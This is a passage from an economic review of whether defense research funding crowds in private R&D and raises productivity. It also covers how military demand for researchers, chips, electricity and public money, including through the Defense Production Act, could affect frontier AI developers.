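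The obvious alternative explanation is that firms do more research because they expect orders for military aircraft. Moretti and colleagues tested military wages and purchases, and also controlled for each industry's future output and, where they had the data, for total military spending. The elasticity stayed much the same. But total military spending also had a positive effect of its own on private research, so purchases may matter as well as research contracts.

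A stricter check would add a constant for every country in every year, which would remove the effect of anything that raised research across all French industries in, say, 1999. The economists could not use it because it made the instrument too weak. Much of the instrument's variation is between countries and years, and relatively little is between industries within a country. When they ignored industry differences altogether and used only changes in national defense budgets, they got similar estimates.

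So the result depends heavily on comparing countries whose defense budgets rose with countries whose budgets fell, and less on the contrast between aerospace and textiles than the design suggests. A government that raises defense spending may also change other policies at the same time. Controlling for research tax credits lowers the elasticity slightly, to 0.476, and controlling for business taxes or the ruling party's politics makes little difference. Allowing each country's trend to curve raises it to 0.780. The effect remains in all of these versions, which is reassuring, but its size depends on how one models slow national changes.

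Leaving out individual countries changes the estimate less. The elasticity is 0.564 without the United States and 0.544 without France. Among the nine countries with above-median defense research relative to GDP, it is 0.694, with a wide margin of error.

Even with a perfect instrument, an increase in one industry's private research is not necessarily an increase in the country's. If aerospace companies expand by hiring engineers away from carmakers, the data show crowding in for aerospace, while the loss to car research is recorded under a different industry. Moretti and colleagues think researchers may well move between industries and countries in this way.

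### Effects across borders

Public research in one country also seems to encourage private research in the same industry abroad. The economists measure this with an average of other countries' public research that gives more weight to closer countries. The elasticity is 0.151 when closeness means similar income per person and 0.909 when it means similar patents. It is also positive and statistically significant for geographic distance and research intensity, but not for similarity in education. These elasticities assume that all the other countries increase their funding together, so 0.909 is not the effect of one foreign government.

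Foreign companies' own research, by contrast, either makes no clear difference to private research at home or goes with less of it, especially where the countries are technologically close. Moretti and colleagues suggest the difference may arise because governments require publication or because the research they fund is more basic. Neither explanation fits a classified weapons project very well.

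The cross-border results are also weaker evidence about defense research. The economists use defense budgets to isolate changes in a country's own public research, but they take its neighbors' public research spending, both civilian and military, as given. If Germany and France both responded to the same promising technology in chemicals, and other countries did not, their responses could look like a spillover from one to the other.

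### The productivity effect

Extra research spending may produce nothing, or companies may have relabeled ordinary expenses as research to qualify for subsidies. Moretti and colleagues therefore test whether research raises total factor productivity, the part of output that labor and capital do not explain. They estimate that if defense research rises by one percentage point of an industry's value added, annual productivity growth rises by 0.08 percentage points, from 0.98 to 1.06 percent. A one-point increase would nearly triple American defense research, which averaged 0.53 percent of value added.

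The buildup after September 11, 2001 raised US productivity growth by only an estimated 0.005 percentage points a year, compared with average growth of 0.4 percent. Over ten years, that would leave output about 0.05 percent higher.

The working paper gives two figures for the rise in US defense research between 2001 and 2004, a third in the introduction and 52 percent in the worked example. The worked example also has it rising from 0.45 to 0.60 percent of GDP, which is an increase of a third. The 52 percent probably refers to dollars, since GDP grew by about 15 percent before adjusting for inflation. The economists also put the gain in other OECD countries' productivity growth at 0.028 percent. If that means percentage points, foreigners gained more than five times as much as Americans from American defense research, which is hard to believe.

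One likely reason is that domestic and foreign research tend to rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate. When the economists include both, the estimated effect of a country's own research falls almost to zero, and nearly all the effect is attributed to foreign research. The French data can't resolve this because their instrument is far too weak for the productivity estimates. The published article still concludes that defense-induced research raises productivity, and the OECD results support a small positive effect, but the precise growth figures deserve little weight.

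### Earlier studies and other data

Older research gave less support to crowding in. In *The Relationship between Federal Contract R&D and Company R&D* (1984), Frank Lichtenberg found that the positive correlation between the two disappeared when he compared the same firms over time. When he later separated companies' sales to the government from their other sales, research contracts no longer had a clear effect, which suggested that firms were responding to government purchases. Moretti and colleagues' tests point the other way, but they also found a positive result for total military spending, so the two accounts are partly compatible.

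When David, Hall and Toole surveyed this literature in 1999, about a third of the studies they counted found that public money displaced private research overall. Displacement was much more common in studies of individual companies than in studies of whole industries or countries. The French results show a milder version of this gap. Spillovers between companies could explain it, but so could a technological opportunity that attracted public and private money to an entire industry. Most of the industry studies in the survey had nothing like a defense instrument to distinguish between the two explanations.

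Later studies of subsidies in general have mostly ruled out that they fully displace private research spending, but have found little crowding in. *The effectiveness of R&D subsidies* (Dimos and Pugh, 2016) pooled dozens of evaluations and reached that conclusion. Saul Lach's 2002 study of Israeli manufacturers found that subsidies stimulated research at small firms but not at large ones. One would expect this if access to credit were the main obstacle, and it is the reverse of the weak French pattern.

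Draca (2013) studied the American military buildup of the 1980s under President Reagan. He found that companies whose procurement contracts grew also did more research and patenting. These contracts cover far more than research. In the figures Draca cites, the Pentagon spent about $16 billion a year on research contracts and another $40 billion to $50 billion on high-tech products. His study therefore comes closer to testing the effect of more military purchases than the effect of military research funding. It also covers an economy in which the Pentagon mattered more than it does now. Pentagon funding averaged around 20 percent of all American research spending after the Second World War and reached about 30 percent around 1960.

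Comparisons of American states also suggest crowding in. Pallante and colleagues found that private research rose in states that received more military research money. State data include the effects of knowledge passing between neighboring companies, which company data can miss. But they have the same weakness as industry data. If a laboratory moves from Ohio to Virginia to be near a military customer, private research rises in Virginia but not in the country as a whole.

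Moretti and colleagues do not compare defense research with other public research, so their results do not establish that a government wanting more private research should get it through the military. They do compare research grants with tax credits, and calculate that the $11.3 billion the federal credit costs each year would produce $30.7 billion of total research if spent on grants, against $14.2 billion as a credit. But that calculation takes an elasticity estimated from defense-driven changes in funding and applies it to grants of every kind. The closest they come to a civilian comparison is a control for public money going to universities and government laboratories. That money had no clear effect on companies' research the following year, though a year is a short time for university science to affect a company's research budget.

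## Whether defense research raises long-run productivity

Moretti and colleagues measured how companies' research spending changes in the year after public money arrives. Research can take much longer to affect an economy's output, and the gains may appear in industries without military contracts. Measuring those gains means following a whole country for a decade or more, which leaves few separate episodes to compare. Three recent studies have done this for the United States, and they agree that government research can produce such gains but disagree about whether defense research does.

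### Tracing appropriations for 15 years

Fieldhouse and Mertens collected research appropriations from 1947 to 2019 for the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, which together usually provide around 90 percent of federal research money. They then read presidential speeches, committee reports and newspapers to find out why each large change in funding happened. They set aside 46 of the 257 large changes because Congress had made them in response to the state of the economy, as with the 2009 stimulus. Most of the others happened for reasons such as a feared missile gap with the Soviet Union or a campaign against cancer.

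They estimate the following equation separately for each quarter h, up to 15 years ahead:

productivity(t+h) = c(h) + γ(h) × change in appropriations(t) + controls + error

Productivity here is total factor productivity in the business sector, and γ(h) is the effect h quarters after the change in appropriations. The controls include past productivity, existing research capital (accumulated research spending, less depreciation) and the share prices of technology companies, which should already reflect any invention that investors expect. Ideally, the part of the change that these controls don't explain is a surprise, unrelated to the path productivity was already on.

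Productivity changes little in the first several years after a surprise increase in civilian research, meaning government research outside defense. If the increase raises the government's total research capital by 1 percent, productivity is 0.08 percent higher after five years (95 percent interval −0.03 to 0.19), 0.16 percent higher after ten (0.08 to 0.25) and 0.19 percent higher after 15 (0.12 to 0.26). State and local governments also build more schools, roads and water systems after such an increase, which helps productivity. Once Fieldhouse and Mertens subtract that contribution, the elasticity of productivity to government research capital is about 0.11.

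Government research capital averages about 6 percent of GDP, so the annual return is

elasticity × GDP / research capital ≈ 0.11 / 0.06 ≈ 1.8

Each dollar of civilian research capital adds about $1.80 a year to output, before subtracting what the government spends to replace the 16 percent of that capital that depreciates each year. Across the reliable versions of the estimate, the return is between 140 and 210 percent. That is roughly three times the return to society that Fieldhouse and Mertens cite for private research.

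The results for defense look quite different. After an increase in defense research funding, productivity is higher than it would otherwise have been from about the second to the eighth year, then lower, although the late decline is generally not statistically significant. With fewer controls, the effect is not significant at any point. The table shows elasticities from four versions of the estimate, with 95 percent intervals.

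| Appropriations used | Civilian research | Defense research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Civilian only, one stock of research capital | 0.11 (0.09 to 0.15) | Not estimated |
| Defense only, one stock of research capital | Not estimated | −0.13 (−1.20 to 0.04) |
| Both, separate civilian and defense stocks | 0.10 (0.04 to 0.19) | −0.07 (−0.27 to 0.40) |
| Civilian without NASA, separate stocks | 0.11 (−2 or lower to 0.58) | 0.20 (−2 or lower to 0.69) |

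The last row shows that the civilian result has limits as well. The moon program accounts for some of the largest changes in the data. Without it, Fieldhouse and Mertens can still estimate the civilian effect on its own, but they can no longer separate it precisely from the effect of defense research.

### What "inconclusive" means

Fieldhouse and Mertens call their defense results inconclusive. Take the version that uses both kinds of appropriation. The same arithmetic as before turns its defense interval into an annual return somewhere between −450 and +670 percent. Zero is in that range, and so are returns three times as high as those on civilian research. (A negative return is possible in principle, for example if a buildup takes engineers away from more productive work.)

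Fieldhouse and Mertens assume that defense research had no effect when they calculate that government research produced about a fifth of postwar productivity growth. Their estimates are consistent with that assumption but do not prove it, so the study is not evidence that defense research does nothing for the civilian economy.

Only the civilian estimate is statistically significant, but that alone doesn't show that civilian research is better. In the version that includes both kinds of research, the two intervals overlap. The defense-only row is stronger evidence of a difference, because its upper limit of 0.04 is below the lower limit for civilian research. But Fieldhouse and Mertens warn that this estimate is probably biased, because defense appropriations may be too weak an instrument in a sample of this size. The estimate also includes some of the effect of civilian research, because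 an increase in defense funding brings up to 93 cents of civilian research capital with each dollar of defense research capital. This should have pushed the estimate up.

The evidence leans toward civilian research raising long-run productivity more than defense research does, mainly because only the civilian benefits are visible. That difference matters to a government choosing what to cut. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025), in *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, note that recent American efforts to reduce deficits cut research funding largely from defense. They conclude that future cuts to civilian research could do more damage to productivity.

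### A rise in private research that reverses

In the same data, for each added dollar of defense research capital, companies' own research capital is up to 85 cents higher after about five years. It later falls to as much as 88 cents below what it would have been without the increase. After an increase in civilian research capital, companies add at most 20 cents per dollar.

The early rise fits what Moretti and colleagues found, and their comparison with the previous year's public funding would not show a fall a decade later. The reason for the fall is less clear. Defense research spending drops in the later years, for every type of research and every kind of recipient, and companies may be cutting their own research in response. In that case crowding in also works in reverse, and a temporary buildup mostly changes when companies do their research. Companies may also have started some projects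 earlier than they otherwise would have, leaving fewer for later.

### Military spending over 125 years

Antolin-Diaz and Surico (2025), in *The Long-Run Effects of Government Spending*, use a different kind of surprise, which is news about future military spending of all kinds, including soldiers, ships and research. Their data run from 1890 to 2015, and the news clusters around events such as the two world wars, Sputnik and the attacks of September 11, 2001.

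They use a vector autoregression, a set of equations in which each variable depends on its own past values and those of all the others. The model has seven variables, including GDP, productivity, government spending and debt, and uses 60 quarters of past values for each. They therefore have to estimate more than 420 coefficients per equation from 504 quarters of data. To make this workable, they start by assuming that the distant past matters little, but the estimates can depart from that assumption if the data support it. When they ran the model on artificial data with no long-run effect, it did not produce a false one.

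When news raises government spending by 1 percent of GDP over the first year, GDP is 0.44 percent higher after ten years (standard deviation 0.13) and 0.31 percent higher after 15 (standard deviation 0.18). Productivity falls at first, and its more lasting rise comes after year eight. Companies also invest and patent less in the first few years of a buildup, but more later.

Expressed as a multiplier (the total GDP gained per dollar of government spending), the result is about 1 in the first year, drops below 1, and then reaches 1.77 after 15 years. The standard deviation by then is 0.66, so the estimate is only slightly more than one standard deviation above 1.

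Antolin-Diaz and Surico attribute the late gains to research, though they call the evidence suggestive. In the short run, a buildup shifts government spending toward equipment and buildings, and the research share falls. Ten years later, though, research is the only category of government spending that is still clearly higher. To check this, they look at surprise changes in government research spending and find even larger and longer-lasting gains in GDP and productivity.

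This check covers all government research, though, including the moon landings as well as the Manhattan Project and President Reagan's missile defense program. It therefore supports the idea that government research raises productivity, but it doesn't show that the defense part does.

### A direct comparison with civilian research

*Directed Innovation Policies and the Supermultiplier* (Ciaffi, Deleidi and Mazzucato, 2026), a working paper from Germany's Hans Böckler Foundation, does separate the two. It uses American data from 1947 to 2018 and a smaller vector autoregression. Its key assumption is that government research spending does not respond to the economy within the same quarter, because budgets take longer to change.

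In their standard model, civilian research raises GDP about twice as much as military research does. But when military research rises, civilian research tends to fall over the first four years, the opposite of what Fieldhouse and Mertens found. Ciaffi and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation with all other government spending held on its usual path, and the gap almost disappears. The table gives the average multiplier over eight years, in dollars of GDP for each dollar of research.

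| Version | Military research | Civilian research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard model | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| Other government spending held fixed | 11.0 | 11.9 |
| Separate regression for each horizon | 7.0 | 8.6 |
| Separate regressions, other spending held fixed | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| Held fixed, leaving out 1947–59 | 21.8 | 47.9 |
| Held fixed, leaving out 1960–70 | 16.7 | 3.5 |

Ciaffi and colleagues conclude that military and civilian research have similar effects. That is hard to accept as a precise finding, because the civilian figure in the last two rows changes more than tenfold depending on which decade is left out. The averages also don't show how the two effects differ over time. With other spending held fixed, the military multiplier is 12.7 by the eighth year and the civilian multiplier is 22.2, although the separate regressions show no such gap. The charts use 68 percent bands, which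 are much narrower than the 95 percent intervals Fieldhouse and Mertens use.

The size of the numbers is another reason for caution. Reviews usually find that a dollar of ordinary government spending adds between $0.60 and $1.50 to GDP. The estimate here is that a dollar of military research adds more than $12 within a year, long before most research could have produced anything useful. More likely, companies were expecting military orders, a problem the industry studies also face. Holding other government spending fixed does not remove that expectation.

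This working paper also responds to Boysen-Hogrefe (2025), which argued that the results of an earlier study by Deleidi and Mazzucato held best for 1966 to 1985 and that military research seemed to displace private research afterward. Ciaffi and colleagues reply that Boysen-Hogrefe reported percentage responses instead of cumulative dollars, and that their own multipliers stay positive in each of his periods. The multipliers are positive, but the one for civilian research from 1985 to 2018 is 96, which is too large to be credible.

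### Why the studies disagree

The evidence depends partly on which wars a study covers. Fieldhouse and Mertens begin after 1945, so they miss the largest military research effort in American history, which they accept may have contributed to the fast productivity growth of the 1950s. Antolin-Diaz and Surico still find large long-run effects when they leave out any two of the First World War, the Second World War and the Korean War, but the effects become small and statistically insignificant when they leave out all three. Their result for military spending therefore depends on a few enormous mobilizations, which are not much like an increase in a peacetime drone budget.

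The Korean War also raises a problem for the research explanation. Antolin-Diaz and Surico observe that it did not bring a large increase in defense research, unlike the two world wars. Yet they still find a long-run effect when they drop both world wars and keep Korea. Something other than research may explain the effect in that case, such as what Ilzetzki (2024) calls learning by necessity, in which factories find better ways to produce because they have more orders than they can handle.

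The studies also measure the effects of different surprises. Antolin-Diaz and Surico estimate what follows news of a whole military buildup. Fieldhouse and Mertens control for past news of such buildups to isolate the effect of research money. They don't fully succeed, since each added dollar of defense research capital comes with up to $1.88 of military equipment. Still, someone could accept both studies and conclude that huge buildups have raised productivity while ordinary changes in defense research have had no detectable lasting effect.

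Different time horizons explain much of the conflict between Fieldhouse and Mertens's results and those of Ciaffi and colleagues. Ciaffi and colleagues average over eight years, and in the main version of Fieldhouse and Mertens's estimate, productivity is also higher from the second to the eighth year after a defense increase. The results diverge only after that. Time horizon does not explain why Fieldhouse and Mertens differ from Antolin-Diaz and Surico, who find their largest lasting gains in the same years that Fieldhouse and Mertens find a decline. Defense research might also take more than 15 years to raise productivity, in which case neither study could provide much evidence of the effect.

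For frontier AI, the delay matters as much as the eventual gain. Even civilian research took about eight years to clearly raise productivity. With a similar delay, the benefits of money spent in 2026 would arrive well into the 2030s. Part of the delay is the time other industries take to adopt a new technology, so the effect on AI research itself could come sooner, but none of these studies measures that effect.

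Defense research's tilt toward development could also matter. In Fieldhouse and Mertens's data, development takes up to 66 cents of each added dollar at the peak of a defense increase. At the peak of a civilian increase, up to 32 cents goes to basic research and 20 cents to applied research, and the money for basic research lasts. *Public R&D Spillovers and Productivity Growth* (Dyèvre 2024) offers some support from company and patent data. According to Fieldhouse and Mertens, Dyèvre found that patents from publicly funded research cite more science than private ones and are more likely to open new fields. He estimates that public research has two to three times the spillovers of private research, and he attributes about a third of the postwar slowdown in American productivity growth to declining government research, more than the fifth to a quarter that Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate.

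But development work can raise productivity. In the 1960s, NASA spent much of its money on contractors who designed and built rockets and spacecraft. Using only NASA appropriations, Fieldhouse and Mertens still find that productivity rises by about 0.2 percent in the long run, though more slowly than in their main estimate. So the large share of development in defense research is probably not enough to explain why the benefits of defense research are so hard to find.

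That makes secrecy a more plausible explanation, since NASA encouraged companies to use its inventions while the Pentagon often classified its own. Results from other countries also support this explanation. De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth*, traced productivity in 69 foreign economies from 1980 to 2019. An appropriation equal to 1 percent of federal research capital raised foreign productivity by about 1 percent after 12 years, mainly because of civilian research. They think open scientific publications are one of the ways the gains spread abroad. This finding fits poorly with the large cross-border effects that Moretti and colleagues reported, although their foreign spending figures combined civilian and military research.

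### Wartime research contracts and the moon program

Studies of single programs can show in more detail where the benefits went, but Clancy notes in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that one program may not represent government research in general.

*America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) studies the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which paid universities and companies to work on radar, medicine and other wartime problems. It finds that these contracts helped create technology clusters that kept growing for decades after the war. This is the best evidence that military research can have lasting civilian benefits. But the federal government had funded little science before then, so the contracts built laboratories and trained researchers in places that had few of either. Frontier developers in 2026 already have both, and a military contract adds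 little to what investors provide. Local growth can also overstate the gain to the country, as in the comparisons of American states.

The moon program had a more modest effect on the places that took part. Kantor and Whalley's *Moonshot* (2025) found that NASA research spending led to lasting growth in local manufacturing, but Ciaffi and colleagues report its multipliers as only about 0.3 during the space race and 0.4 afterward. An earlier draft had local multipliers of 2.4 and 3.8, so the estimates appear to depend heavily on method. The national benefit could still be larger than the local figures, because comparing counties misses anything that helped all of them equally, such as better electronics.

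The moon program was also unusual in its size and its deadline. Like a military project, it got its funding from Congress largely because of rivalry with the Soviet Union. But NASA, a civilian agency, wanted its technology to spread, whereas a contractor that developed the same guidance system for a missile might not have been free to sell it to anyone else.

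## Competition for researchers, chips and public money

At its peak in the mid-1960s, the moon program employed about 400,000 people, many of them engineers whom other employers would gladly have hired. Military programs also take people from other work. How much that work suffers depends on how quickly the number of engineers can grow. Economists measure this as the elasticity of supply, the percentage change in the number of people in a field when pay rises by one percent.

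### More researchers or higher pay

Suppose companies in some field spend $2 billion a year on 10,000 researchers at $200,000 each, and keep that budget fixed. The government then adds $200 million for military projects in the same field. Pay rises until the researchers' total pay reaches $2.2 billion.

| | Before | Supply elasticity of 0.2 | Supply elasticity of 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average pay | $200,000 | $216,500 | $203,800 |
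| Researchers in the field | 10,000 | 10,160 | 10,792 |
| On military projects | 0 | 924 | 981 |
| On the companies' own projects | 10,000 | 9,236 | 9,811 |

The military gets over 900 researchers in both cases. With the low elasticity, 764 of them come from the companies' own projects, compared with 189 with the high elasticity. Roughly 1 / (1 + elasticity) of the new money goes into higher pay, which is five sixths in the first case and one fifth in the second.

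Scarce labor can also make crowding out look like crowding in. Suppose pay rises by 10 percent and the companies, trying hard to keep their staff, let only 2 percent of their researchers go. Their research spending rises by 7.8 percent. An economist with only the spending figures would record an increase in private research, even though fewer people were doing it.

### Goolsbee's wage data

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, argued that the United States was much closer to the low-elasticity case. He compared federal research spending with the wages of scientific workers in the Current Population Survey, a monthly government household survey. Wages rose significantly with federal spending, particularly for physicists and aeronautical engineers. According to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999), the data covered 1968 to 1994,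 and mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers also gained. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defense work, did not.

That contrast makes a general rise in engineers' pay an unlikely explanation for the result. Orders for military aircraft are harder to rule out as a cause, because aircraft factories also need aeronautical engineers.

Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of how well research policy works may be 30 to 50 percent too high, because they count researchers' higher pay as added research. If so, a program credited with $100 million of added research would have produced $67 million to $77 million, and the rest, about a quarter to a third, would have been higher pay. The Forbes ASAP column went further and reported that most of the money had gone into salaries.

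The higher pay also affects companies without a federal contract. Goolsbee's example is a computer manufacturer that has to pay more for electrical engineers because the government is hiring them. This is a problem for any study that compares funded companies with unfunded ones. If federal money has made research more expensive for the unfunded companies, the funded ones will look better even if they have gained nothing.

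### Staff and pay in the OECD and French data

Moretti and colleagues estimated similar equations for the number of research workers and for average pay per research worker, to find out how much of their own result was due to higher pay. The table shows the changes that follow a 10 percent rise in public research. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of the added payroll due to higher pay.

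| Data and method | Research workers | Average pay | Higher pay as a share of added payroll |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OECD industries, simple correlation | +1.0% | +0.7% | 40% |
| OECD industries, with the defense instrument | +1.4% | +1.7% | 54% |
| French industries, with the defense instrument | +3.9% | +0.1% | 2% |
| French companies, with the defense instrument | +1.1% | +0.3% | 22% |

Moretti and colleagues take the simple OECD correlation as a sign that researchers move fairly easily between industries and countries, because staff numbers rise more than pay. But pay's 40 percent share is, if anything, larger than Goolsbee's range implies. In the estimates that use the instrument, neither OECD figure is distinguishable from zero.

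The staff counts also include people working on the publicly funded projects. In the OECD data, the government pays for about 8 percent of business research on average, so a 10 percent increase in government funding should add about 0.8 percent to research staff even if companies hire nobody at their own expense. In the simple correlation, the same increase goes with a 1.0 percent rise in research staff.

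The data on French industries support crowding in much better, because staff grew almost as fast as private research spending (4.0 percent) and pay barely changed. However, a narrow industry or a single company can hire from other industries or companies without affecting the national wage, so the French data do not show how many more researchers the whole country could find.

Another odd result is that employment outside research rose by 3.2 percent in the same French industries. Moretti and colleagues suggest in general that research can create jobs by leading to new products, but a single year would be a short time for that to happen. Orders for military equipment would explain the increase more easily.

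So the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Defense money probably adds researchers to the industries that receive it, and some of the measured increase is probably higher pay. The share that is higher pay depends on the field, particularly on how long it takes to train a researcher.

### The people frontier developers need

The scarcest people in frontier AI are those who have designed and managed very large training runs. Only a few companies do this work, so few people have the experience, and a university cannot provide it in a year. In the summer of 2025, Meta reportedly offered some researchers packages worth more than $100 million. One such package is almost nine times the $11.5 million of military money known to have been committed to frontier developers. Competition between private companies sets this pay, and direct military contracts are currently too small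 to affect it much.

Defense technology companies could have a larger effect, because investors fund their hiring, expecting future military orders. Anduril, which makes drones and military software, raised $2.5 billion from investors in June 2025. There is some evidence that these companies and the frontier developers draw on the same people. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, was previously an engineering director at Palantir. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned him as a part-time officer, along with senior executives from OpenAI, Meta and Palantir. In December 2024 OpenAI agreed to work with Anduril on defenses against drones, which puts some of OpenAI's staff on a military problem.

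These individual cases don't show how many researchers have moved. Military and civilian projects also probably compete for only some of the same people. A drone company mostly needs people who can make a small vision model run reliably on a battery, which is a different skill from training a large language model. Classified work generally requires American citizenship, and many leading researchers are not citizens. The think tank MacroPolo found that among top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022, about as many had earned their first degree in China as in the United States. The citizenship requirement makes the supply of researchers for classified projects smaller and probably less elastic, but it also limits how many researchers those projects can take from a frontier developer.

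### If AI does more of the research

Frontier developers increasingly use their own models to write code and run experiments. To the extent that a model can replace a researcher, a company that loses researchers to a military project can run more copies of the model instead. Goolsbee's argument is then weaker, because the supply of research labor depends on how many chips the company can get rather than on how long it takes to train a physicist.

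Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers and 100,000 chips. If a shortage of good ideas limits its research, a military project that takes 20 researchers reduces that research by around 2 percent. A project that takes 2,000 chips reduces it by much less, because the company drops only its least promising experiments. If models propose and run most of the experiments, losing the chips does more harm than losing the researchers, because the company can then run 2 percent fewer models to do its research.

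Senior researchers may be an exception. Someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running, and that decision affects more work when thousands of copies of a model carry it out. Losing one of the few people who make such decisions well could set a developer back more than before, even as most research jobs become easier to fill.

### Chips, memory and electricity

The supply of advanced chips is nearly fixed over a year because a new factory takes years to build. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and only three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all of the stacked memory the chips need. Until new factories open, each chip that goes to a military data center leaves one fewer for civilian developers.

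Some military demand is clearly for the same hardware that civilian AI uses. In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for US government customers, including about 1.3 gigawatts of new capacity and data centers for secret and top-secret work. Not all of this is for the military. If Amazon spent the full amount evenly over five years, each year's spending would equal about 2 percent of the capital spending that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta planned for 2026. That would be enough to slow some civilian projects slightly, but far too little to stop them.

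Classified computing may take up more hardware than its workload requires. A commercial cloud company can rent idle chips to another customer overnight, but generally not if they are on an isolated classified network. Drones compete less directly with frontier AI for chips, since their onboard processors are smaller and usually don't need stacked memory.

Military money can also add to the supply of chips. *Pentagon to oversee $3 billion effort to strengthen microchip supply* (Albon, 2024) describes a program to create production capacity specifically for the military's advanced chips. This capacity does not produce more chips for frontier developers, but it could keep some military orders out of the queue at TSMC.

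Electricity is another constraint, often because of the equipment needed to deliver it. ENR, a construction trade magazine, reported in 2026 that utilities were citing rapid growth in demand from data centers. A representative of American electrical manufacturers told Utility Dive that backlogs for distribution transformers had improved somewhat but were still a year or more, about twice the historical wait. Military bases and data centers that need transformers are in the same queue.

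### Priority orders

The government can put its defense orders ahead of others in these queues. President Truman signed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, and promised that it would give defense orders "top priority", according to a Hudson Institute paper on reforming the act. Title I lets the president require companies to fill certain orders before others. A supplier that receives such a "rated" order must pass the rating on to its own suppliers, so a rated order for a missile can also give priority to the order for its chips.

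If a chipmaker ships 100,000 AI chips a month and is already selling all of them, a rated order from the Pentagon for 5,000 would make every other customer wait about a day and a half longer. If the Pentagon repeated the order every month, civilian customers would get 5 percent fewer chips each month. An order for half of the output would have a much greater effect, and the company could not refuse it merely because a civilian customer had offered more money. Ordinary military purchases, by contrast, have to compete on price.

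The Pentagon places roughly 300,000 rated orders a year, and some of the hardware in its AI systems may well have come through them. But there is no publicly known case of a rated order taking chips or computing away from a frontier developer.

In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive that he would invoke the Defense Production Act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms for using its models. Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) called the steps under consideration unprecedented. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, argued that the legality depended on what the government was demanding. Putting the Pentagon ahead of other customers for an existing product would be close to the act's usual purpose, whereas making a company change its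 product would not. The Pentagon later cancelled Anthropic's agreement but is not known to have used the act against the company.

The act came up again in November, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. The Washington Post reported that Hegseth and other officials had discussed using it as leverage to get Huang reinstated (recounted in Cook, 2026, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*). The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* notes that the act does not let a president choose a company's executives. But an unnamed official said it could force Nvidia to shift more production to military projects. The Pentagon told Cook that the discussions "never happened". Even so, a large chip buyer now has some reason to plan for such an order, perhaps by stockpiling chips or spreading its purchases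 among suppliers, either of which would cost money.

Officials have used the act's other powers more openly. In June 2026 the Pentagon was arranging "voluntary agreements" under which munitions suppliers could discuss shortages together without breaking competition law. Michael Cadenazzi, the official in charge, said this would let them "essentially collude" (Roque, 2026, *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*). A similar agreement among memory and chip companies could help them find bottlenecks sooner, though it might also help them keep prices up.

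The Defense Production Act could help civilian AI get electricity. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play* explains that in March 2026 President Trump gave the Department of Energy direct authority over contract allocation for energy needs. In April he declared grid equipment, gas, coal and other energy supplies essential to national defense, which allows the government to pay for more production under Title III. More transformers would help data centers as well as other electricity users. Under Title I, officials could also make manufacturers serve American customers before foreign ones, which would speed up American data centers but slow those abroad.

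These declarations had little funding behind them. ENR noted that they named no projects or funding, and an environmental lawyer told Utility Dive that only about $323 million remained for fiscal 2026. The Pentagon requested $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027, but $30 billion of that depended on a reconciliation bill that is unlikely to pass. The act was due to expire in September 2026, according to Defense One's *Defense Business Brief* (2026). In late October, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that the latest money had gone to a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York.

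### Civilian science budgets

Military AI also competes with civilian science for public money. In its budget request for fiscal 2026, the White House proposed to raise defense spending by 13 percent and to cut the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the country's university research in computer science, by more than half. Congress rejected most of that cut and in January 2026 reduced the foundation's budget by about 3 percent. Some researchers still lost funding, because the administration had meanwhile cancelled more than a thousand of the foundation's existing grants.

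Past budgets do not show a regular trade-off between military and civilian research, since the deficit reductions that Fieldhouse and Mertens examined fell mostly on defense research and largely spared civilian research. A large military budget therefore doesn't have to reduce funding for civilian science, but a government that wants to expand one while limiting total spending may well cut the other.

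Such a cut could be expensive. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that if Congress funded all the research increases it authorized in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, American productivity would be 0.2 to 0.4 percent higher after seven years or more. The civilian increases alone would add over $40 billion to output in the peak year, which exceeds the total outlays under the act's research provisions over a decade. These figures are for the whole economy, and the effect on frontier AI could be much smaller because private companies do most of that work.

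But universities still train the researchers those companies hire, and federal grants support many of their doctoral students. A computer science doctorate takes about five or six years, so if a government cut those grants in 2026 to pay for military AI, frontier developers would notice little at first but would have fewer new researchers to hire in the early 2030s.

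## How contract design and government data change the effect

National estimates of the effect of defense research average over very different contracts. One contract may be for a particular aircraft coating, and another for any idea that could help the Air Force. In 2018 and 2019, the US Air Force held competitions for both kinds of contract at the same time. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) uses this overlap to compare them.

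The Air Force ran the competitions under the Small Business Innovation Research program, through which federal agencies pay small companies for research. In conventional competitions, the Air Force named the product it wanted, such as a conductive material to replace silver paint on aircraft. In open competitions, which began in May 2018, a company could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might use. An open award paid about $50,000 for three months of work, and a conventional award paid $150,000 for nine months. Winners of either could then apply for $300,000 to $2 million to build a prototype.

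### Narrow winners and narrow losers

Three evaluators scored each proposal separately, and the Air Force funded the highest-scoring proposals until the money ran out. If there was enough for 20 awards, the 20th company got one and the 21st got nothing, although their proposals were about equally good. So a large gap in how such companies fared afterward was probably due to the award. Howell and colleagues include companies of every rank, but give more weight to those near the cutoff and adjust for rank. Their main sample has 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the program. They track outcomes to January 2023.

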